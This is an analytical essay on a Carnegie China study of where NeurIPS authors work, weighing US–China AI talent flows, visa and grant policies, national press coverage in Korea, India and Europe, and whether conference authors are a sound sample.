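The United States still attracts researchers from third countries, but the share of them who work there has probably fallen since 2022. That year it was at least 35%, a minimum that assumes no US-origin researchers had left. If the United States kept 89% of its own researchers in 2022, as it did in 2025, the share was about 42%. A fall from 42% to 35% in 2025 would be smaller than the drop among Chinese researchers, but in the same direction.

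### The researchers who were already there

Attraction can also mean that people who come to a country stay. The best evidence on this is the follow-up Sheehan and Zhuang published in December 2025, ten months before Zeyi Yang's article.

Sheehan and Zhuang began with the sample behind the tracker's first edition, the 675 people who wrote 175 papers chosen at random from the 1,428 at NeurIPS 2019. Of these people, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were studying or working at a US institution. Sheehan and Zhuang used LinkedIn, personal websites and similar public sources to find where those 100 were in 2025. If someone had both a company job and a university post, they used the affiliation under which that person published.

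Of the 87 who were still at US institutions, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. More than half of the 41 worked for seven large companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia.

With only 100 people, sampling error puts the true share who stayed between about 79% and 92%. This is close to the historical rate of around 90% for Chinese researchers who came to the United States for doctorates and stayed long term, so six years of worsening relations had not produced a mass departure from this group. However, the study classifies institutions by headquarters location, so a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory would count among those who stayed. The number living in the United States could therefore be a little lower than the 87 at American institutions.

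The ten who went back had a disproportionate influence. Two, including Yang Zhilin, founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms, and five became professors at top Chinese universities. In September 2026, Times Higher Education correctly repeated the figure of 87 in an article about a growing exodus of Chinese academics, and added that those who returned were "very high impact".

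The study's design also limits what can be learned from the 87 about younger people. All of them had reached an American institution by 2019, before the pandemic and the 2020 proclamation on Chinese students, so someone who turned down an American doctorate in 2022 could not appear in the group. Sheehan and Zhuang themselves say that the United States has kept the people it had, but that a larger share of talented Chinese researchers now seem never to come.

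Researchers who still come to the United States may also be less likely to stay. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that about 70% of the AI researchers around them stay in the country and 30% return to China. This is one person's impression, but it fits with the recruiting at NeurIPS 2025, where the large Chinese technology companies ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou were looking for returnees.

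Six years may be too short to show who will return to China. *China AI Atlas*, an early-stage website by Tech Buzz China and China Research Collective, tracks groups of doctoral graduates through their OpenReview profiles and reports that those who return usually do so after seven to ten years. If that is right, some of the people who were students in 2019 have yet to decide whether to return.

### China's visas and grants

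The visa in Zeyi Yang's article is the K visa, which China launched on 1 October 2025 for young people in science and technology. Applicants need at least a bachelor's degree from a well-known university in China or abroad, or experience of related work at one. Unlike other Chinese work visas, the K visa does not require a Chinese employer or a letter of invitation. The launch came just over a week after President Trump announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, and Chinese state media played up the contrast.

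Getting the visa was difficult. When Domino Theory, a small news outlet, called the Chinese consulates in Los Angeles and Tokyo that autumn, both advised anyone who hoped to reach China soon not to apply. The Shanghai immigration office told a recruiter that it had received no detailed instructions. Three immigration lawyers in the United States and India did not know the requirements either.

The caution was partly due to public anger in China, where many young graduates cannot find work. A hashtag about the visa had more than 60 million views on the social media platform Weibo before the launch. The Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, denied that an "immigration crisis" was coming, as Dawn reported. China has been far more relaxed about visitors. Shanghai Municipal Government's *K visa launched to attract STEM talent* (2025) gives 13.64 million visa-free entries by foreigners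 in the first half of 2025, up 54% on the year before, but few of these visitors come to lead research.

The terms of one national grant programme are public. The National Natural Science Foundation of China's *Call Guidelines for Research Fund for International Scientists in 2026* (2026) offers foreign citizens 200,000 yuan a year if they recently finished a doctorate, 400,000 if they are at least associate professors, and 800,000 if they are senior scientists with an international reputation. That is about $28,000 to $112,000 a year at the exchange rate used for the Chinese salaries above. The money is for research costs. Grants last one or two years, holders must spend at least nine months of each year at a Chinese institution, and nobody can receive the same type twice.

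"Lucrative" overstates the offer. A scientist with a permanent post elsewhere would have to leave it for most of the year in return for funding that might run out before a doctoral student could finish. The East is Read's *China adds science funding for young global talents as Trump cuts U.S. research budget* describes one of the stricter schemes, an NSFC programme that requires the young overseas scientists it funds to resign their foreign jobs and work full-time in China.

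It is too early to call these measures a failure, because the study could hardly have detected a success. Researchers submitted their papers to NeurIPS 2025 months before the K visa existed, and the grants in the 2026 call pay for projects that start in January 2027. The low number of foreigners in the 2025 data describes China's position at the start of its latest campaign, so the headline about incentives that do not work is wrong to treat it as the campaign's result.

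Older programmes have had time to work, and they did bring people to China, though mostly not foreigners. China has run national recruitment schemes since 2006, the best known being the Thousand Talents Program of 2008. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* summarises a working paper that tracked ethnically Chinese scientists who published in elite chemistry, physics and life science journals. The number who moved back to China each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, and more than half of the nearly 10,000 returnees came from the United States. The working paper did not cover AI, and ethnicity was inferred from names. If AI researchers returned in the same way, the Carnegie China study would record this as a higher retention rate, not as recruitment from abroad.

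The K visa may have a similar purpose. Dan Wang, the China director of the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Domino Theory that it is probably meant for people of Chinese descent in the United States and Europe. Many of them earned their first degrees in the West, so they would count as foreign arrivals in a future edition of the study.

There are some signs that foreigners with no tie to China are coming too. Academics told Teng (2026), for the AFP report *Overseas scholars drawn to China's scientific clout, funding*, that Chinese institutions now attract people whom no government scheme has targeted, especially early in their careers. Magzter's copy of the story, *TOP SCIENTISTS ARE CHOOSING CHINA*, gives the example of Mejed Jebali, a Tunisian doctoral student in AI at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who was impressed by the scale of research there and the speed of building. China keeps no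 official database of foreign scientists who move there, so it is hard to say how common such cases are.

China had 380,000 foreign students in the 2024–25 academic year, according to Times Higher Education's *Asian and African students flock to China for STEM degrees* (2026). Interest from Asia and Africa was strong, but the total was still below its pre-pandemic level. Students who take their first degree in China and later publish at NeurIPS will count as Chinese-origin researchers in the study. Only those who come after their first degree, as Jebali did for a doctorate, could add to the 118.

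## The third reading: a warning about US visa and research policy

Damien Ma has used the study to argue that the United States is keeping out researchers it needs. On 15 October 2026 he spoke to the National Committee on United States–China Relations (NCUSCR), a non-profit organisation in New York. The talk is recorded in NCUSCR's *The Most Important People in the U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). The organisers introduced it with the workplace shares for 2022 and 2025 and asked what the United States could do to attract and keep top AI researchers.

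In a November article in *The Washington Post*, Ma recommended, according to 凤凰网, that the United States rescind a proclamation from President Trump's first term that restricts the entry of Chinese graduate students. Ma's reason was that America's rapid progress at the AI frontier depends largely on top talent from China.

That dependence is real whether or not the proclamation contributed to China's rise. Researchers of Chinese origin make up 36% of the American workforce in the study. Fortune (2025) reports that all 11 founding researchers of Meta's superintelligence laboratory were educated outside the United States and seven were born in China. The claim that American visa rules helped put China ahead is separate and needs evidence about causes.

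The two careers that 凤凰网 takes from the article are poor examples of what repealing the proclamation would change. Kaiming He earned his doctorate in Hong Kong and then joined Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, so he did not need an American student visa to become a leading researcher. Fei-Fei Li earned her first degree at Princeton, and the proclamation does not apply to undergraduates. A better example would be someone who gave up on an American doctorate in 2021 and studied in Beijing instead, but few people of that age are famous yet.

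An earlier Carnegie Endowment working paper had called the Trump administration's visa limits on Chinese graduate students "overly broad". The study gave Ma new figures to support a view that Carnegie researchers already held. Most other people who argue about Chinese students either wrote before September 2026 or rely on other evidence.

### The rules in dispute

President Trump issued Proclamation 10043 at the end of May 2020. It stops Chinese nationals from entering the US on student (F) or exchange (J) visas for graduate study or research if they have ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. China uses that strategy to direct civilian science and technology towards military use. The White House said in a fact sheet that the proclamation would end China's ability to use graduate students to steal intellectual property and technology.

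Officials apply the proclamation according to where applicants have studied or worked, regardless of what they have done. ChinaFile, an online magazine, objected that many Chinese universities have some link to the military, and cited a Georgetown University estimate that the proclamation could bar up to a quarter of the Chinese graduate students who come each year. The known totals are lower. TIME reports about 1,000 revoked visas, and FDD (2025), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says the rule kept out nearly 3,000 students. Neither figure includes people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

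In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas. Two weeks later Trump announced that a trade deal would let them attend American colleges, which The Wire China (2025) called an about-face. More than 277,000 Chinese nationals studied in the United States in 2023–24, about a quarter of its foreign students.

In July 2026 the administration limited student visas to four years (Chen, 2026, *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*). The administration said the change would reduce visa fraud and protect national security, while legal experts condemned it (Quaggin, 2026, *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students*). Four years is short for a doctorate. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI finished one in that time, which The Straits Times describes as about two years faster than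 the standard.

The administration has also proposed fees on foreign graduates who stay to work. The largest, which The Next Web mentioned in its report on the study, is a $103,265 charge for each new H-1B visa. Employers apply for these visas, and many foreign graduates need one to keep working after their student status ends.

A second charge would come earlier in a career. *You Can't Build Golden Science Without Global Talent* (Custer, 2026) describes a plan to charge universities $70,000 for each foreign student in optional practical training, which lets graduates work temporarily on a student visa. A two-year extension for science and engineering graduates would cost another $30,000. If both proposals took effect, the fees for keeping one foreign AI graduate through training, extension and a new H-1B visa could total about $203,000.

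A proposed US rule could also sharply restrict federally funded research collaboration with China, according to *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. Critics told the newspaper that the rule could bring a "near-complete decoupling". It would not directly change the Carnegie China figures, which cover where researchers work but not whom they work with.

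China's exit restrictions of 15 September 2026 add a barrier to leaving China. The News International reports that they cover people who violate export controls, and does not single out AI researchers. If officials use the restrictions to keep researchers in the country, China's retention rate will rise even if the researchers' preferences about where to work stay the same.

### The case for admitting fewer Chinese students

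The security argument does not depend on how many researchers each country has. A State Department spokesperson told APS News (2025) that the United States would not tolerate the Chinese Communist Party's "exploitation of U.S. universities" or the theft of research to strengthen its military. If one graduate student can carry valuable work to a military laboratory, a government might reasonably accept losing many harmless students to prevent it.

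How many students to exclude depends on how common such cases are. The American government's China Initiative, which began in 2018, led to charges against more than two dozen academics, according to TIME. Charges don't prove guilt, and two dozen cases are weak evidence about students as a group. To argue that the proclamation is too broad, ChinaFile quotes William Evanina, a former counterintelligence official under Trump, who said that 99.9% of Chinese students come without malicious intent. But the remaining 0.1% would have been about 277 people in 2023–24, which would still concern a security official.

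Some people who want to cut student visas are angry about matters unrelated to AI. *If China targeted our elections, why reward it with 600,000 student visas?* (2026), a Fox News opinion article published two months before the Carnegie China study, followed a televised address in which Trump accused China of stealing American voter files. The article called for major reductions in student visas, partly because universities offer "enormous espionage opportunities".

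Another objection is that the United States trains its competitors. Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman, called it "absurd" to train researchers from a country that aims to surpass the United States in emerging technologies. Matt Sheehan's follow-up has evidence for both sides. Most of the Chinese-origin researchers stayed, so the United States kept most of the benefit, but the ten who went home included Yang Zhilin, whose company now competes with American laboratories. Anyone who thinks a few exceptional people decide the contest will worry about those ten more than their small number would otherwise justify.

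The same statistics can support opposite policies. *Out-of-Date*, a Law in Action blog post, treats the Chinese share of top AI researchers at American institutions, nearly 40%, as a security risk. Ma treats a similar dependence as a reason to admit more people. The post does not use the new study, and its figure resembles MacroPolo's 38% for 2022. Such a figure indicates how much American AI would lose if these researchers left and how many people foreign intelligence services might approach, but not which danger is greater.

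Other restrictionists want to protect university places for Americans. The Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favours less immigration, reported on 3 August 2026 that the State Department had issued far fewer student visas to Indians and Chinese between May and August 2025 than in earlier years. The centre said a continued decline would "greatly benefit American students and our national security". Its report appeared seven weeks before Carnegie China published its results.

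The Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, replied the next day with *Will fewer Chinese students make the US 'safer'?* (2026), which also came too early to cite the study. The editorial said that the centre had offered no evidence of a threat, and blamed the fall in visas on suspended interviews, social media checks and other American measures. It argued that fewer foreign students would not automatically mean more places for Americans, because many foreign students help run laboratories and pay full fees that support courses and scholarships. Citing American government data, it said that foreign students bring in about $55 billion a year and support more than 400,000 jobs.

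Those totals cover every subject, so they are a poor guide to AI doctorates, and many doctoral students receive funding instead of paying fees. The point about laboratories is more relevant. The editorial also defends a flow of students that may leave China with fewer researchers. According to Ma and Yang, tighter American visa rules are one reason more researchers stay in China.

### The case for keeping the door open

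Supporters of open admissions argue that the United States has more to lose than China. Two think tanks made this argument before the study came out. The Quincy Institute, which favours restraint in foreign policy, did so in March 2026. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) followed in June and called reviving the inflow of foreign talent the single most important way to preserve American leadership in technology.

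Whether Americans could fill the vacant places is harder to settle. Three weeks after the study, Custer relied instead on a report from the Hoover Institution and Stanford, which found that American school mathematics scores had dropped over 20 years to below the global average, and that the proportion of foreign students rises with each level of degree. If so, it would take many years to train Americans to replace the researchers whom visa rules kept out. The study's figures are consistent with this, since only 13% of the tracked researchers took a first degree in the United States, but that low share could also mean that too few Americans get the chance to become researchers.

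In the same month, Paola Sapienza took a position that some restrictionists could accept. The Hoover Institution's *America Is Closing the Door to Talent* opens with the steep fall in illegal crossings at the Mexican border, which Sapienza credits with making the country more secure. Sapienza then warns that officials are quietly rewriting the separate rules through which the United States recruits top technical talent. The opening argument uses border figures, not the Carnegie China count.

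In *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, written ten months before the study, Jakub Kraus (2025) saw a gap in policy more than a deliberate choice. He recalled that when an interviewer asked the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, for the administration's philosophy on recruiting the world's best AI researchers, Kratsios largely sidestepped the question.

China's own universities weaken the case both for restrictions and for repealing them, because restrictions will not stop China from training frontier researchers at home, and repeal may not persuade those researchers to leave. Allen and Wong Leung argued in *Trump's Crackdown on Chinese Students Ignores a Startling New Reality* (*New York Times*, 2025) that Gallagher's reasoning overlooks how far Chinese science has already come. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*,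 reported a similar conclusion from Hoover and Stanford researchers in July. They found that visa curbs and export controls alone can no longer close the talent gap, because China now produces frontier researchers who never trained abroad.

The dispute was still open in November, when Brookings' *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?* brought together experts who disagreed. Brookings presented the exchange as a debate about scientific discovery in general, and its summary did not mention AI researchers.

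### Did visa rules cause the change?

Visa policy could have caused the United States to lose first place only if it kept a large number of Chinese researchers away. If Chinese-origin researchers had been split between countries in 2025 as they were in 2022, the United States would have had about 40% of all the tracked researchers and China about 34%. The shift of Chinese-origin researchers away from the United States was therefore large enough to change which country ranked first. If visa rules caused about half of that shift, the United States would have tied with China without them.

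Where Chinese researchers went can help show whether better jobs in China or American visa barriers kept them from the United States. Better jobs in China should reduce moves to all foreign countries, while American visa barriers should send some people to Britain, Canada or Singapore instead. The table compares the actual figures with what they would have been if those for the United States and for all other foreign destinations had fallen by the same proportion.

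| Where Chinese-origin researchers work | 2022 | 2025 | 2025, if all foreign destinations had lost equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 56.6% | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| United States | 31.8% | 21.2% | 22.9% |
| Other countries | 11.6% | 10.1% | 8.4% |

The share of Chinese researchers in other countries did not rise, which suggests that people were mostly choosing China over any foreign country. The US share fell 1.7 points more than it would have in a proportional decline, and sampling error alone probably does not explain the difference. Visas are one possible reason. On this estimate, barriers specific to the United States account for about a sixth of its lost share of Chinese researchers, and China would still lead by about 41% to 35% without them.

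A sixth is probably too low an estimate of the effect of visas. Some students want an American doctorate or none, and would stay in China if refused a visa rather than go to Toronto. The calculation counts them as people China attracted. It also cannot separate the effect of visas from that of other American problems, such as fear of investigation or the cost of living.

The number of people the proclamation is known to have stopped also looks too small to explain the decline. If 31.8% of the 5,903 Chinese-origin researchers had worked in the United States, about 630 more of them would have been there, or roughly 1,600 more across all NeurIPS 2025 authors. FDD's total of nearly 3,000 students covers several sciences as well as engineering, and more than half of them would have had to become authors at this one conference to fill the gap. Even the Georgetown estimate of one quarter, applied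 to everyone regardless of when they arrived, would have lowered the American share from 32% to only 24%, compared with the actual 21%. The effect could be larger if AI students come disproportionately from the universities that the proclamation targets, or if many stopped applying.

The timing also suggests other causes. According to Sheehan and Zhuang's figures, the American share of Chinese-origin researchers fell by 24 points between 2019 and 2022, more than twice the later fall. Many authors in 2022 had started graduate school before the proclamation. The growth of research at Chinese universities fits this early fall better, although pandemic closures of consulates and borders in those years complicate the comparison.

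The share of researchers working in the United States also fell among those the proclamation does not cover. The Carnegie Endowment found a decline among Indian researchers, and the share among researchers from third countries probably fell by roughly a sixth, compared with a third among Chinese researchers. Something besides a rule aimed at China was therefore reducing the American share. The larger fall among Chinese researchers could come from the proclamation or from China's job market, since both affect them in particular.

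Staff records from DeepSeek show that visa refusals often don't explain why AI researchers work in China. More than half of the 356 researchers credited on the company's seven main papers had never held an affiliation outside China, according to the Hoover Institution (2026). Some of them may have been refused entry to the United States. But most of those who had trained there also went home, and they must have obtained visas to study. The length of their stay did not help predict whether they returned. Difficulty in getting a work visa could have pushed some of them out, so this evidence weakens the case against student visa rules more than the case against later barriers.

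Carnegie China could test the proclamation's effect better with data it already has, which cover each researcher's education from first university through graduate school. If the proclamation mattered, retention should have risen more among graduates of China's defence universities than among graduates of universities of similar quality without close military ties. A barrier to student visas would increase the number of researchers who never left China, whereas better jobs should also bring back more people with American doctorates. The published retention rate combines those who never left with those who returned.

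### When newer rules will appear in the data

Authors submitted their papers to NeurIPS 2025 in mid-May, about two weeks before Rubio promised to revoke visas. Most had chosen where to study much earlier. The data therefore reflect the first Trump administration, the pandemic and the Biden years far more than anything the second Trump administration has done.

The workplace shares may reflect a decline in Chinese enrolment in the United States that began before Trump returned to office. Enrolment fell by about a quarter, from a peak of 372,000 in 2019 (a Quincy Institute figure) to 277,000 in 2023–24. Both totals include undergraduates and students of every subject, so they don't measure the loss of future AI researchers.

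US entry rules take longest to affect who publishes at NeurIPS. A student who failed to get a visa in the summer of 2025 might otherwise have started a doctorate that autumn and published there around 2028 or 2029. The four-year limit wouldn't affect a doctoral student arriving in autumn 2026 until 2030, though it could discourage applicants immediately. Fees on work visas should have an effect sooner, because they apply to people who are already publishing and looking for a job. China's exit rules could also have a quick effect, since they apply to people with established careers.

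Among Chinese-origin researchers working abroad, the share in the United States fell from 73% in 2022 to 68% in 2025. If the next edition of the tracker uses NeurIPS 2028, it will reflect the first results of several American and Chinese measures at once. A much steeper fall in that edition, with more of these researchers in Britain, Canada or Singapore, would be stronger evidence than anything in the present study that American policy was driving researchers away.

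## How Indian, Korean and European coverage read the result

Korean and Indian articles on the study focused on their own countries, although it compared the United States and China. A Korean newspaper reported South Korea's place in the ranking, while a Hindi one asked why India had fallen so far behind. Ma and Yang had invited this focus, since the Carnegie Endowment page says beneath the study's title that Asia outside China is rising "while Europe falters", and three of the study's six key takeaways concern other parts of the world.

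After China and the United States, the tracked researchers most often came from Europe, South Korea and India. The figures below are from 헤럴드경제 미주판, which counts Britain separately from Europe for workplaces and presumably for first degrees too.

| | Share of first degrees, 2022 | Share of first degrees, 2025 | Retention rate, 2025 | Tracked researchers working there, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
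| Europe, without Britain | 7.2% | 6.4% | 60.1% | 706 |
| South Korea | 4.8% | 5.7% | 77.2% | 487 |
| India | 6.2% | 4.0% | below 60% | fewer than 271 |

Europe had the fourth-highest retention rate, and Singapore was the sixth-largest workplace, with 271 people, so India must rank below Europe on retention and below Singapore as a workplace.

Only the change in India's share, a fall of 2.2 points, is clearly too large to be chance. The 2022 sample was small enough that a share of this size could be wrong by almost a point in either direction. South Korea's rise of 0.9 points is therefore borderline, and Europe's fall of 0.8 points could be due to sampling error.

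As with the American workforce, a group can grow while its share falls. If the number of authors rose in line with accepted papers, the number of Indian origin increased by about 40% between the two conferences and the number of European origin nearly doubled.

### South Korea and Singapore

The headline in 헤럴드경제 미주판 on 26 September translates roughly as "Top AI talent choose China over the US … Korea 4th". The article, a dispatch from Beijing by Yonhap, South Korea's national news agency, is mostly about China and the United States.

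South Korea ranks fourth only because the list treats continental Europe as a single entry. Among individual countries it is almost certainly third, since one European country would need 69% of the continent's 706 researchers to match it. China still has nearly nine times as many of these researchers as South Korea, and the United States has seven times as many.

South Korea compares better by population, with about nine tracked researchers per million people, close to the American figure of ten and three times China's.

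KAIST ranks third, above MIT (fifth) and Stanford (sixth). This is a remarkable result for one university but weaker evidence about the country. South Korea has a seventh as many researchers as the United States, so KAIST outranks every American institution only because its share of the national total is much larger.

Ma and Yang also single out South Korea's 77% retention rate, but that rate doesn't count arrivals, which are few. About 590 of the tracked researchers took a first degree in South Korea, and about 450 of them work there. Since 487 work there in total, only about 35 came from elsewhere. South Korea therefore lost roughly 100 people on balance, and its workforce is almost as home-grown as China's. The Yonhap dispatch gives the numbers entering and leaving China and the United States, but not South Korea.

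Older Korean coverage is a poor baseline for measuring South Korea's progress. Asia Business Daily, reporting on the tracker's second edition, put the country's share at 2% in both 2019 and 2022, but Ma and Yang give 4.8% for 2022. Anyone who compared the old 2% with the new 5.7% would conclude that the share had almost tripled in three years, but most of that difference comes from switching editions.

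The National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th in the institution ranking, and Nanyang Technological University rose from 29th to 16th. Singapore has 271 tracked researchers, nearly as many as Britain's 312. South Korea produces about 11 of these researchers per million inhabitants, far more than China or the United States. At that rate Singapore, with about six million people, would have produced fewer than 70. Most of the 271 therefore probably took their first degrees abroad, which would make Singapore more like the United States than China in its reliance on foreign-educated researchers.

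### Europe

Ma and Yang write that Europe has "continued to falter". They note that China's retention rate has passed Europe's 60%, and that ETH Zurich and the University of Oxford, previously the top European institutions, have both dropped out of the 30-place ranking. The Next Web, which was founded in Amsterdam, cited both departures in the short description of Stan's article and concluded that Europe had "lost ground".

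The evidence for a decline is mixed. Ma and Yang acknowledge that Europe has become a slightly more attractive place for these researchers to work since 2022, and MacroPolo reported a slight improvement for continental Europe, Britain and South Korea between 2019 and 2022. Europe's gains in both periods were on the measure that put China ahead of the United States.

Europe also appears to attract more researchers than it loses. About 660 of those tracked took their first degrees there, and about 260 of them left. About 310 others arrived, a net gain of about 50. If the figure for first degrees includes British universities, Britain's 312 researchers should count in Europe's workforce too, which raises the gain to about 360. Either gain is small compared with the American gain of 2,145, but China and South Korea both have net losses.

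The United States has declined more than Europe by the same standards. Its share of first degrees fell by a third, compared with a ninth for Europe, and its workplace share fell by a quarter while Europe's rose. The United States started much higher, which is the main reason Ma and Yang describe it as extending its lead and Europe as faltering.

Europe's retention rate may overstate how well European countries keep their graduates. It treats the continent as one region, so someone who studies in Paris and works in Zurich counts as having stayed. A French or Italian minister worried about losing graduates would find the national rate more useful, and it would be lower than 60%.

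ETH Zurich and Oxford both lost their places in the institution ranking, but the reason is hard to determine. Europe, if Britain is included, has more tracked researchers than South Korea and Singapore combined, but they are spread across many countries and universities. ETH Zurich and Oxford could each have added researchers since 2022 and still dropped out because Asian universities grew faster.

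Some British coverage had treated the same conference as a defeat for Britain before Ma and Yang published anything. City AM, a London business newspaper, published figures from *The Economist* under the headline "China overtakes UK in AI talent race". But Britain was already behind in 2022, when China employed 27.1% of the tracked researchers and all other countries except the United States combined employed 26.5%.

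City AM also wrote that leading researchers were staying in China "rather than moving to Britain or Europe", which better describes America's loss of researchers than Europe's experience. Chinese-origin researchers working outside China and the United States together rose from 5.4% of the whole sample in 2022 to 5.8% in 2025.

### India

On 22 November, the Hindi daily Dainik Jagran published the harshest national verdict. The headline of *AI टैलेंट की जंग* (2026) translates as "The war for AI talent: scientists made in China's factory, America skims the cream; where does India stand?" The article says that India trails on almost every measure and that its best AI researchers leave for the United States.

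The article relies on the Carnegie China study but wrongly assumes that the 10,280 researchers whose careers Ma and Yang traced were everyone with a paper at the conference. It opens with three scientists whom it calls the real "rock stars" of technology. Two of them, Fei-Fei Li and Kaiming He, are the examples Ma had used in *The Washington Post* earlier that month. The third is Anima Anandkumar, a graduate of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras who works at the California Institute of Technology and is known for neural operators, AI models that learn to simulate physical processes.

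Anandkumar's career fits the article's complaint, with a first degree from India and a job in the United States. Li's does not fit the headline about China's "factory", because the study classifies researchers by where they took their first degree, and Li's is from Princeton. The headline also overstates the share of China's researchers who go to the United States. Of those who took their first degree in China, 69% stay and 21% go to the United States. The study does not show whether that 21% are the strongest researchers, because Ma and Yang count every author equally.

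Dainik Jagran blames India's position on its failure to keep its experts. India does struggle to keep them. MacroPolo found that only a fifth of researchers of Indian origin were in India in 2022. If the proportion was the same in 2025, about 80 of the roughly 410 tracked researchers with Indian first degrees worked there.

Even if India kept all 410, it would still have fewer than South Korea's 487 and only a tenth of China's total. South Korea, with about 52 million people, now produces more of these researchers than India does with more than 1.4 billion. India's larger problem is that so few of its undergraduates go on to publish at this level, and better retention alone would not solve it. No Indian institution made the ranking in either year.

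One finding complicates the complaint about America. Ma and Yang report that the share of Indian researchers working in the United States has fallen, and they list this among the signs that India is faltering. For a country worried about a brain drain, the fall could equally be good news if the researchers who no longer go to the United States are staying in India, but not if they are going to Europe or Singapore instead.

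Another Indian newspaper, Hindustan Times, published *The Brains Who Powered China's Surprising AI Leap* (2026) on 21 August, before the study appeared. The article credits a university laboratory with nurturing the scientists who are now chasing Anthropic and OpenAI through "ingenuity and imitation", and pictures Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI with Tang Jie, Yang's former teacher. It gives more weight to teaching than to the salaries and visa rules that dominated discussion of the study a month later. It also suggests a more useful lesson for India than the loss of famous emigrants does, because a country has to train researchers before it can try to keep them.

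### Two contestants or more

Most of this coverage accepted that the contest is between the United States and China. IANS told its Indian readers that the two countries remain the dominant centres of frontier AI research, and The Straits Times ran The New York Times's article under a headline about them, even though Singapore had just placed two universities in the top 20. Dainik Jagran described India as a supplier to one of the two rivals. The Yonhap dispatch gave South Korea a larger role, as the leader of the countries behind them.

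The study gives other countries a larger role than that. About a quarter of the tracked researchers work outside both China and the United States. That share has fallen so little since 2022 that the change could be sampling error. The data therefore don't firmly support Ma and Yang's statement that the two countries are extending their lead in attracting talent.

Other countries also supply three in ten of the tracked researchers in the United States. These roughly 1,050 researchers outnumber all those tracked in Europe, including Britain. If half of them left for jobs in Seoul, Zurich or Bengaluru, the share of tracked researchers working in the United States would fall from 34% to about 29%. China's lead would grow from about 6 points to between 11 and 12, even if no researchers moved to China.

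## Whether NeurIPS authors are the right people to count

Every ranking in the coverage, from KAIST's third place to India's poor showing, depends on treating NeurIPS authors as the world's best AI researchers. The News International called them "the world's leading AI researchers". 虎嗅网's *全世界的年轻人，想去哪里做研究？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on where young scientists want to work, was more careful, giving the workplace shares but adding that conference authors are only one kind of sample.

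The choice of sample matters more for the 2025 result than for the 2022 result because the lead is smaller. Even a large error about whom to count might not have erased the American lead of 19 points in 2022, but a similar error could erase the Chinese lead of 6.4 points in 2025.

### The case for using NeurIPS

Ma and Yang acknowledge on the Carnegie Endowment page that they cover only one conference. They argue that using the same conference each time allows fair comparisons between years, and that NeurIPS authors are "the elite talent most likely to take the technology to new frontiers".

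NeurIPS was about as selective in 2025 as it was in 2019 and 2022. Its main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, or 24.5%, according to NeurIPS. MacroPolo puts the acceptance rate at 25.6% for 2022 and 21.6% for 2019.

The comparison between years is less reliable, because Ma and Yang studied the same conference but replaced MacroPolo's random sample with authors who had complete profiles. If those authors differ from the rest, part of the apparent change since 2022 comes from the new method.

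### How many researchers can be "top"?

NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022, while Ma and Yang count 5,823 for 2025. The acceptance rate held steady because submissions to the main track also doubled, from about 10,400 to 21,575. Unless the number of equally able researchers doubled in those three years, the 2025 authors are a less select group despite the steady acceptance rate.

MacroPolo's description of NeurIPS authors as the top 20% of AI researchers has a similar weakness. The 20% figure resembles the conference's acceptance rate, which applies to papers, not people. Someone who submits four papers, each with an independent one-in-four chance, has a 68% chance of getting at least one accepted. The rate also excludes researchers who never submit to NeurIPS.

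Some of the growth may come from counting more kinds of NeurIPS paper. The 5,823 papers are 533 more than the main track accepted. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the poster sessions also included a track for datasets and benchmarks and another for position papers. NeurIPS reports that the datasets track received 1,995 submissions, and accepting a quarter of them would add about 500 papers. Ma and Yang therefore probably counted all three tracks. This hardly affects the result, since the extra papers make up only 9% of the total. China would need a lead of about 70 points among their authors for these papers to account for its whole lead.

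Counting a larger group favours China only if Chinese institutions have a bigger share of the ordinary accepted papers than of the best ones. Older data suggest that researchers from China once showed a similar pattern. In its analysis of the 2018 conference, MacroPolo found that Chinese-born researchers did about 25% of upper-tier research but only about 9% of the most elite research.

For 2022, MacroPolo also reported on a narrower group, roughly the top 2% of researchers, and found that the United States was "far and away the leading destination" for them. That result can't settle the question for 2025, because the United States also led comfortably among all NeurIPS authors in 2022 and has since lost that lead.

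Ma and Yang do not give a top 2% result among their headline figures or key takeaways. They could produce something close to one, because NeurIPS sorts the papers it accepts into tiers. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 77 orals (papers presented as talks), 683 spotlights and 4,515 ordinary posters.

The orals alone would give too small a sample. With four to seven authors per paper, 40% of them traceable, they would yield between about 120 and 220 people, and the estimated gap between the two countries could be off by 11 points or more in either direction. Adding the spotlights would bring the sample to at least 1,200 people and reduce the error to around 5 points, which would be enough to show a large American lead among the strongest papers, if one exists.

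### Researchers who publish elsewhere or not at all

Leading American AI companies keep much of their most valuable work secret. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish full accounts of how they train their best models, so someone who works only on those models may never publish at NeurIPS. Chinese companies reveal more, but often in their own technical reports, which a count of conference papers also misses. The Hoover Institution used such reports to identify DeepSeek's researchers.

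China's lead of 6.4 percentage points amounts to about 1,650 people if it holds for all 25,677 authors. It would disappear if the United States had 1,650 more researchers of the same standard who don't publish at NeurIPS than China does. The largest American laboratories could plausibly employ that many, although some of their staff do publish there, and Google ranks seventh among the conference's institutions.

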